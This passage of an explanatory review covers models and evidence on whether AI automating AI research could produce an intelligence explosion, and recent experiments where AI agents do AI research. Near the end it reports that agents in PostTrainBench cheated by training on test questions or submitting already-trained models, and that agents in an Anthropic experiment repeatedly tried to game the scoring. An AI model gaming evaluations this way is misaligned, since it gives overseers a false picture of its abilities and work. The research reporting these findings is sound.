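The ratio *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates, and therefore the projected date, also depends on λ. If λ were 1 and β were lower, so that *r* stayed at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

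### Why progress need not head for infinity

In the accelerating case, the formula reaches infinity about 19 months after full automation. Ord shows that this depends on treating improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, AI improves in rounds, because developers must design, train, test and deploy a system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

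If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any period. Each one makes a finite improvement, so the total is finite as well. Infinite growth by a particular date therefore has two requirements:

- The generation times must shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. Rounds of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, fit into one year. Rounds of a half, a third and a quarter of a year also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, and their total has no limit.
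- The gains must add up to an unlimited total, although each gain can be smaller than the last.

A system must meet both requirements to reach infinity in a finite time. If every round of improvement takes at least a day, it can't do so, however large each improvement is.

Growth can still be fast when improvement comes in rounds. In Bostrom's equation, d*I*/d*t* = *I*² when recalcitrance falls as fast as intelligence rises, so intelligence reaches infinity in finite time. If the same rule applies once per round, each round adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the levels after each round are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each round took three months, for illustration, the system would be more than three million times its starting level after 15 months. The percentage growth rate rises in every round, but the level is always finite.

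Growth of this kind is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. The standard equation can't describe it, because any *r* above 1 makes growth reach infinity in a finite time. Ord describes it with a slightly different equation, d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log(*A*). This could apply if *A* is the number of automated researchers and each becomes a little more productive as their number grows. Such growth is rare in continuous models, but Ord expects it by default in models with rounds.

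Ord's result also raises a practical difficulty for the 17-month projection. By the end of the projection, software quality doubles about every two weeks, but large training runs can currently take three months or more. If each generation of models still took three months, it would have to be about a hundred times as good as the last. Otherwise, developers would have to shorten training runs or keep improving the same model without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues consider both possible but say it is unclear how far either can go.

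The rounds differ greatly in length. Developing a new way to make chips can take decades, improving the main stage of a model's training takes months, and rewriting the software that surrounds a finished model can take seconds. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of gains soon, because each improves only a small part of the system.

The path Ord finds plausible has four phases. Progress is at first exponential, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over their work, each round of improvement takes less time and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, it levels off as the system approaches some limit. The middle phases could easily compress years of progress into months.

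### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

The standard model treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

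Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, instead divides AI research into many tasks. AI can then improve in capability, which is the share of the tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Efficiency includes doing the tasks better as well as doing them with less compute.

A software-driven intelligence explosion requires AI to improve fast enough in both efficiency and capability, because in the long run either one can limit the whole process. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little compute for the tasks it can already do, but people still have to do the rest, and their work eventually limits progress. If only capability improves, AI can do nearly every task, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the total amount of machine labour doesn't grow while ideas keep getting harder to find.

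How much people hold things up depends on whether plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. Suppose people could produce an amount *L* of research on their own. With unlimited machine labour, the most that people and machines can produce together is

*L* × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ (sigma) measures how well tasks can stand in for one another. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks. If σ is 0, tasks can't replace one another at all, and research can speed up at most tenfold. That matches the usual arithmetic for a bottleneck that takes up a tenth of the work. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. The same remaining tenth can therefore rule out an extreme explosion or barely matter, depending on a number that nobody has measured well for AI research.

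Tadepalli calculates a return for each of two kinds of improvement, and both returns must exceed 1 for an explosion. These returns are similar to *r* but don't assume full automation, so they apply while AI is still taking over tasks.

The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. On the central estimates, a given amount of compute produces about 2.5 times as much each year, while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. The model expresses these as continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, so the efficiency return is 1.07.

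Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of all AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation non-profit METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that an AI system completes in half its attempts. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling appears to automate about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives a capability return of 3.45.

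Both central estimates are above 1, so an explosion follows from them. But the efficiency return could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52, and the capability return anywhere from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from their ranges of uncertainty:

| Returns above 1 | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Both, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
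| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% figure is the share of model runs that produce an intelligence explosion when the inputs come from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli says explicitly that it isn't the probability of an explosion. Different ranges or a different model would give a different share.

A more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of runs where efficiency grows slowest and in 85% of the fifth where it grows fastest. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ about tenfold, so the model mainly shows that people should measure how quickly AI is getting cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance.

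An explosion in this model can also be very gradual, because the definition only requires the growth rate to keep rising. At the central efficiency return of 1.07, it rises very slowly. Tadepalli doesn't calculate how slowly. By a rough calculation from the equations, if λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes nine months, as the central estimate implies, progress would take about 15 years to become ten times as fast. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column about a model of feedback across the whole economy, likewise says that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks, but that the effects may take many decades when the feedback is only just strong enough.

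The model leaves out some routes to a faster explosion. It assumes the share of tasks that AI can do never reaches 100%, so it can't describe what happens after full automation. If AI became far better than people at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as greater efficiency at that task. The model also leaves out a major obstacle, researchers' need for compute to run experiments.

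### How close current systems are

Tadepalli's condition concerns where progress leads in the long run. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback is strong enough now for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI can keep speeding up AI progress without additional human researchers or compute. This can happen before AI research is fully automated, and full automation doesn't guarantee it. Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion. It isn't sufficient, because the acceleration could be slight or brief.

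The loop has three links. More research produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI adds to the research. The strength of each link is the estimated percentage change in its output that follows from a 1% change in its input. If the product of the three strengths is above 1, progress accelerates.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. The calculation then works like this:

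1. Algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year, while research inputs have also roughly tripled. So a 1% gain in efficiency takes about 1% more research effort.
2. Raising a model's score by one point takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient.
3. Each point therefore costs about 15% more research effort. If a model that scores one point higher increases research effort by more than 15%, each point more than pays for the next.

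Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On these figures, Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence of how much each point adds to productivity, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. An average of 15% would have required roughly a ninefold gain.

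The real figure for those 16 points was probably lower than 9%. According to the paper, the staff very likely overestimated their gains. Research also depends on compute, so making people four times as productive doesn't quadruple the research.

However, an average over 16 points could hide a sharp rise. If the first eight points had added 3% each and the last eight 15% each, the total gain would still have been nearly fourfold, and the latest models would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

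The threshold is uncertain too. Each point would have to add only about 11% if a 1% increase in research effort improved algorithms by 1.4% instead of 1%, but 22% if it improved them by 0.7%.

The paper concludes that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating in a self-sustaining way, but that the feedback appears to be strengthening and could pass the threshold soon. Chan and colleagues also think that newer systems are probably getting close to it. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the economists behind the estimate call it "very loose" and a first draft. They add that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

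The acceleration might not last even if AI passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of AI development more than others, which could produce a temporary growth spurt. For example, suppose training a model has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage eventually needed no compute, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other stage.

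The acceleration could also be narrow. The loop can continue even if better algorithms only make AI better at designing algorithms. AI might improve rapidly at mathematics and programming, where it can quickly check its own answers, but slowly at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might also discover methods that work for everything else.

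Other loops could push progress past the threshold sooner. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. Cheaper AI lets a company run more automated researchers. When the model includes this second effect, the effect adds to the main loop and can start an acceleration that the main loop couldn't start alone. Despite the apparent conflict, this can be true alongside Tadepalli's finding that strength in one area can't make up for weakness in the other, because Cunningham and colleagues describe the strength of the loops at one moment, while Tadepalli describes where they eventually lead. Progress could accelerate for a while and then slow down as the weaker area began to limit it.

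### Why the models can't settle the question

All these projections extend numbers from the recent past into conditions that nobody has observed. The historical values of λ and β come from years when compute was growing quickly, but a software-driven explosion would have to continue with roughly fixed compute. If many recent software gains worked only because compute was growing, the true *r* is lower than the estimates. But it could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main stage of training. It is also unclear how much a shortage of compute would slow automated researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this in two ways, with conflicting results.

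The models also treat λ and β as constants. Physical limits will eventually push *r* below 1, and Chan and colleagues don't know how much progress is possible before then. If *r* stays at 1.39 for only three doublings, little changes, but if it stays there for twenty, software becomes a million times as good in less than two years. Davidson and Houlden call their model "extremely basic" and have little confidence in its specific numbers.

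Better measurements would be of limited help. Several of the central estimates lie close to the threshold, so a small error can turn a predicted acceleration into a predicted slowdown. Ord adds that even a perfect measurement of today's returns can't confirm or rule out infinite growth, because that depends on returns at every later level. Suppose that some measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This growth is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, the measure would never reach infinity.

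The choice of measure also matters. Ord gives the example of the average time an AI system works before it makes a mistake. If the system became perfectly reliable at a fixed set of tasks, that time would become infinite, even if the system could do nothing else. METR's time horizon has a similar weakness, so a vertical line on a chart of it wouldn't by itself show that AI had become superintelligent.

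Finally, the equations do not account for governments, voters or company boards. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A company whose AI could do all its research might still be forbidden to use it that way, or choose not to.

AI companies have some of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend running AI for their own research, and they ask companies to publish it. They also suggest randomly giving some research teams more labour and others more compute, to see which speeds up the work. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times.

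## What past research shows about diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Once AI does AI research, progress accelerates only if the research workforce grows faster than the work gets harder. The best record of how research gets harder comes from other technologies. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms, using a simple identity:

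growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If a technology improves by the same percentage every year while the number of people working on it grows, each researcher must be contributing a smaller share of that improvement.

In the 2017 working paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity was falling in almost every area they studied. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year for chips and about 5% a year for crop yields, with a similar decline for work on cancer and heart disease. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

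Thorstad treats this pattern as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, but we can't tell from falling productivity alone whether progress would speed up. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an 18-fold rise in researchers means that each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the last. If each doubling of density had also doubled the research workforce, the workforce would have grown much faster than the number of researchers needed. Density grew by about 35% a year and research effort by 6.8%, so *r*, the returns to research effort, was about 5.

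For the US economy as a whole, research effort grew by 4.3% a year. If productivity grew by about 2% a year, *r* was below 0.5. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but the same feedback would have made progress slow down in the economy as a whole and accelerate in the other case.

The estimate of *r* for chips is probably too high for AI. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Only labour would grow in a software-driven explosion, so Chan and colleagues expect a lower *r*.

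### Estimates for AI research

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made this comparison for three fields of AI: computer vision (interpreting images), reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and language models. For each field, they compared an existing estimate of how fast the software was improving with growth in the number of published papers, their stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three fields.

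The uncertainty is large. Each interval below has a 90% chance of containing the true value, if the model and the data are sound. The last column shows each interval as the improvement in software that doubling research effort would bring.

| Field | 90% interval for *r* | Improvement from doubling research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.069 to 3.212 | 2.1 to 9.3 times |
| The other two fields | 0.727 to 2.094 | 1.7 to 4.3 times |
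| | 0.380 to 2.708 | 1.3 to 6.5 times |

Two of the three intervals include values below 1, so the data for those fields are compatible with progress that fades. The interval for language models is entirely above 1, but its lower end is barely so. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software improvement for each field, without yearly figures, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

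Counting papers, or their authors, is a crude way to measure research effort. The transformer relies on a technique that came from computer vision, so a count of papers about language leaves out some of the work behind the transformer. If the missing work grew more slowly than the counted work, the true *r* is higher than the estimate.

Past growth in compute inflates estimates of *r*, because a software-driven explosion would have to happen without that growth. In an appendix, Ho and Whitfill estimated the size of this effect using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, when its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff 2.3-fold and the efficiency of AI software threefold. From OpenAI's budget, they guessed that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third. That gives an *r* of about 0.96 when both grow. If only labour grows, the simplest assumption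 is that *r* shrinks by two-thirds, to about 0.3. The same correction lowers the central estimates from the paper counts to between 0.4 and 0.6.

If that assumption is right, the main published evidence for acceleration becomes evidence for fading once compute stops growing. The 17-month projection leaves this out, although it matters more than the width of the intervals.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

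The correction assumes that labour can partly make up for a lack of compute. With more researchers, a company might design its experiments more carefully, reject bad ideas before testing them or learn more from small tests. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each soon becomes useless without the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, separates the two cases. A growing workforce can keep speeding up research on fixed compute if σ is above 1, but fixed compute caps the workforce's contribution if σ is below 1.

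Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests that compute and labor are good substitutes.

But the models also grew enormously. Suppose a company has enough research compute for ten experiments near the size of its best model. If its research compute and its best model both grow tenfold, it can still run only ten. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of such experiments instead of raw compute. As each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, the companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow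 negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

If the second version is right, a software-driven explosion is possible in Whitfill and Wu's model only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Even a fixed team of human researchers would then keep accelerating, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. More efficient algorithms don't remove the obstacle, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and for the frontier model by the same proportion.

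Neither estimate is strong evidence. Both use only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot. The first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

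The proposed way to avoid the compute bottleneck is to learn from smaller experiments. If researchers can learn just as much from a test at a thousandth of the scale, they can run a thousand times as many. But that is a one-off gain, so to stop compute from limiting progress, they would have to keep finding ways to learn as much from smaller and smaller tests.

The ceiling on the speed of software progress might also be high. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula in which researchers and compute are mild complements. In that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers with no extra compute would improve software about 30 times as fast as now. If that pace lasted, it would fit years of progress into months, which is enough for an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense.

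### Gains that appear only at large scale

Learning from small experiments works only if they show what will help large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the most important improvements of the past decade would have looked modest in small experiments.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" examines the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of language-model training between 2012 and 2023. The researchers took a small modern model, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All the improvements they tested, including the switch to the transformer, together made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Even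 with generous allowances for improvements they couldn't test, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

Most of the missing efficiency appeared when Gundlach and colleagues increased the scale. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the kind of network that was standard before 2017. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching a fairly easy level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. If the trend is extended to the compute that developers used in 2023, an early transformer would be about 350 times as efficient as an LSTM. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text adds another factor of 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress that the researchers could reconstruct.

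Small experiments can also mislead researchers. The better rule replaced an earlier one that was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson reports a related finding from a research group at the University of Chicago: the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm.

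Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about scale in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted equations to the results of published models and found little sign that better algorithms had changed how performance improves with scale. But compute and algorithms advanced together over those years, so their effects are hard to separate in past results. Gundlach and colleagues could vary them separately, which makes their evidence better on this point. However, their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so their figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation.

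The value of *r* depends heavily on which estimate of software progress is used. The table below gives rough values of *r* based on estimates from Gundlach and colleagues and from a survey of the evidence by Cunningham and colleagues. The calculation assumes, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that research effort, including compute, triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* |
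|---|---|---|
| Main training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Main training at frontier scale, reconstructed from experiments | 2.1 times | 0.7 |
| Main training, from past results | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

These estimates cover different periods and different parts of the work, so we can't tell from the table which *r* is right. But the table shows that researchers can agree on how fast effort is growing and still disagree about whether progress would accelerate, just because they measure the software differently.

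Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large models, but they suggest this was because developers expected to have much more compute every year and looked for algorithms that would make good use of it. If compute stopped growing, developers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at the scale they already had, though nobody knows how many of those there are to find.

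### Data

AI also needs data to learn from. Chan and colleagues report a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to provide useful examples for systems that are more capable than they are.

How much this matters depends on how much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most of what is called algorithmic progress actually comes from better data, but the measurements are less clear-cut. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web-text datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, although the best new dataset reportedly brought a tenfold gain.

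The proposed solution to data shortages is for AI to produce its own data. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem, check the answer automatically and learn from the result. AI can also filter existing text and write new practice problems. This approach suits AI research well because an AI system can change a program and soon measure whether it runs better. It suits biology less because cell cultures take just as long to grow when AI runs the experiment. Data shortages are therefore more likely to make an intelligence explosion uneven across fields than to stop AI from getting better at AI research.

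### Tasks that are hard to automate

An AI system could do most of AI research and still have to wait for people to do the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones finds that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the tasks left to people hold back the others.

Under Tadepalli's formula, if no task can make up for a shortage of another, going from 90% to 99% automation raises the limit on the speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold. On Tadepalli's central estimate, the limit rises from about 370-fold to more than 100,000-fold. Each further task that AI learns can therefore raise the limit a great deal, which is the main way around this bottleneck. In theory, fast enough automation can keep the remaining tasks from holding back progress, but Chan and colleagues point out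 that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

*Does AI speed up research?* describes a model, proposed by METR researchers Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, in which an AI system is like a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people had missed. The apples are possible improvements, so progress is fast while some are within reach and then slows sharply. In March 2026, AI systems seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work. A more capable model is a taller robot, so the loop of AI improving AI continues only if the improvements each model finds help developers build the next one before those within reach run out.

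### Waiting and working in parallel

Some research takes time no matter how many researchers work on it, and the clearest case is a large training run. Eth and Davidson point out that developers could make these runs progressively shorter, because algorithms keep making training more efficient, and could also improve a finished model without retraining it.

A company that uses efficiency gains to shorten its training runs gives up some improvement in its models. If training becomes four times as efficient, a company with fixed compute can train a model of the old quality in about three weeks instead of three months, or train for the full three months and get a model with four times as much effective training. It can also train for six weeks and get twice as much effective training. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much waiting for training runs would hold back progress.

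Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, looks at a broader limit, which is how much research can be done in parallel. A factory that doubles its staff and equipment can make the same product twice as fast, but two research teams that make the same discovery achieve hardly more than one. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results. Experiments also contain steps that have to wait for earlier steps. Faster chips would shorten these steps, but more chips wouldn't.

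Standard growth models ignore this limit. They assume that enough researchers could make progress as fast as anyone likes, even with today's tools. Trammell adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time. One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. What happens after full automation depends on how quickly this technology improves:

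- If it keeps pace with the growing number of automated researchers, the standard models still hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI technology in general, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually held back past progress more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. If so, historical estimates of *r* contain almost no information about the limits of coordination, because research rarely ran into them. Automated researchers have some advantages in coordination, since they can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a million copies may explore far fewer ideas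 than a million people would.

Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as speeding up the training of the small language model NanoGPT, to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed time. The point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work would show how many can work usefully in parallel. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that number can rise. Until someone runs such tests, the limit on useful parallel work is a good reason to distrust projected dates for an intelligence explosion, but only a weak reason to expect that none will happen.

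### The most useful measurement

We could narrow the range most by learning how much faster AI software improves when a company gets many more researchers but no more compute. We would then know whether to use the historical estimates of *r* as they stand or cut them by two-thirds or more.

Ho and Whitfill suggest randomized experiments on research teams, as do Cunningham and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues add that the experiment would be cheaper with AI labour in place of human labour. Their cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

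Doubling the number of researchers is probably too small a change to settle the matter. The table shows how much effective research effort would rise if the number of researchers grew and nothing else changed. It uses the standard formula and assumes that compute initially accounts for two-thirds of research effort.

| Researchers and compute are | σ | Twice as many researchers | 100 times as many |
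|---|---|---|---|
| Good substitutes | 2.58 | 1.3 times | 20 times |
| Between the two | 1 | 1.3 times | 4.6 times |
| Complements | 0.5 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Perfect complements | 0 | no increase | no increase |

Except in the extreme case in the last row, the theories predict almost the same result from a doubling, so a manager's guess wouldn't be accurate enough to show which is right. Their predictions for a hundredfold increase differ clearly. A company couldn't hire that many people for an experiment, but it could run that many AI agents on a narrow problem if they were good enough to stand in for researchers.

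The test would also have to check whether the agents' discoveries still work at full scale, because Gundlach and colleagues found that results from small models can be misleading. This check requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have. Ho and Whitfill think experiments are the best next step but doubt that they will settle the question.

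## Experiments in which AI systems do AI research

The growth models describe what happens once AI can do the work of AI researchers, and experiments can show how much of that work it can do today. In 2026, researchers have set AI systems tasks ranging from speeding up a training program to writing a conference paper. The systems do best when they can score an attempt quickly and try again, and much worse when they have to decide what is worth trying or notice that a line of work has failed.

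### METR's time horizons

Tadepalli's model took one of its main inputs from METR's time horizon, which METR measures in four steps:

1. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them.
2. An AI system attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve to the system's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

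A time horizon of 12 hours means that an AI succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people 12 hours. It doesn't mean that the AI works for 12 hours, or that it could replace someone for that long.

In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon of any model would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March already thought this was much too low.

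The doubling time has shortened too. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. An intelligence explosion would also shorten the doubling time, but companies greatly expanded their training by trial and error over the same period, so we can't tell from the trend how much AI contributed.

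Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The table shows how much such dates depend on the inputs. It starts with Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and gives the month when the time horizon would reach 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. The first and last rows use the ends of METR's 95% confidence interval.

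| Time horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | June 2028 | November 2029 |
| 12 hours | January 2028 | March 2029 |
| 66 hours | February 2027 | October 2027 |

The dates span almost three years, and even then the AI would fail half the tasks of that length. The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could already do nearly all the tasks in METR's collection. Few of them were very long, and METR had often estimated how long people would need for the long ones instead of timing them.

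Newer models' abilities are even harder to estimate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR chose to handle the data. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models remain weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. In the title of METR's own account of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

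AI systems can sometimes complete tasks much longer than their time horizon. Jack Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI*, describes MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks from METR and the research group Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one of them in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch believe a person would need two to 17 weeks. Even if the task would take a person only two weeks, the AI's work cost about $3 for each hour of human work it replaced, far below the $100 an hour assumed earlier for one of Tegmark's programmers. But this was one success, and no model has solved the hardest tasks in the set.

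### Research with a score to improve

Some AI research consists of raising a model's score on a test. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on post-training, which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent got a small raw model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one high-end chip. It had to find its own training data and write its own code. The researchers repeated this with four models and seven tests, and compared the results with the versions released by the models' developers.

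These are the average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent overall:

| Target test | Raw models | After the agent's training | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling other software correctly | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Programming | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
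| Weighted average of all seven | 7.5% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The agent closed about a third of the gap, mostly through gains on one test. Some of the improvement may only be better formatting, because the raw models often failed just by answering in the wrong format. Showing them a few worked examples, without any training, raised their average to 18.1%.

Agents did beat the developers in three cases. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to call software correctly 89% of the time, against 67% for Google's own version. The comparison is uneven in both directions. Developers use thousands of hours of chip time, but they want a model that is good at many things, while the agent needed only one high score. Rank and colleagues also caught agents cheating, for example by training on the test questions or submitting a model that the developer had already trained.

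Scores on this benchmark rose quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. Opus 4.5 reached 17.1% two months later, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% in early 2026. Developers have since released several stronger models.

AI did better against people in *Automated weak-to-strong researcher* (2026), an experiment at Anthropic by Wen and colleagues. The problem was to find the best way for a weak model to teach a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Each method's score is the share of the possible improvement it achieves. If a weak teacher got 60% of answers right and the strong model could reach 80% with perfect teaching, a score of 0.5 would mean that the strong model reached 70%.

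According to Tokenfeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world*, human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could share their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 after five more days. In the example above, these scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%.

But all these experiments used very small models. When Anthropic tried the best method on a model it sells, the effect disappeared. Gundlach and colleagues found that small experiments can mislead researchers. That risk applies here too, and it may be especially high for AI researchers that can run thousands of small tests. The agents also repeatedly tried to game the scoring.

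Anthropic had also given the agents the problem and the way to score it. Identifying a problem and finding a way to measure it are often a large part of research, and this experiment didn't test whether the agents could do that.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar test on NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train in as few steps as possible. The starting program needed 3,290 steps, and the human record is 2,600. The company suspected that agents in its earlier experiments had relied too heavily on other people's published improvements, so it gave the agents in this test no internet access. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but none of the agents found a fundamentally new method. The best models were also better at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results, so at least this kind of judgement seems to improve as other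 abilities do.

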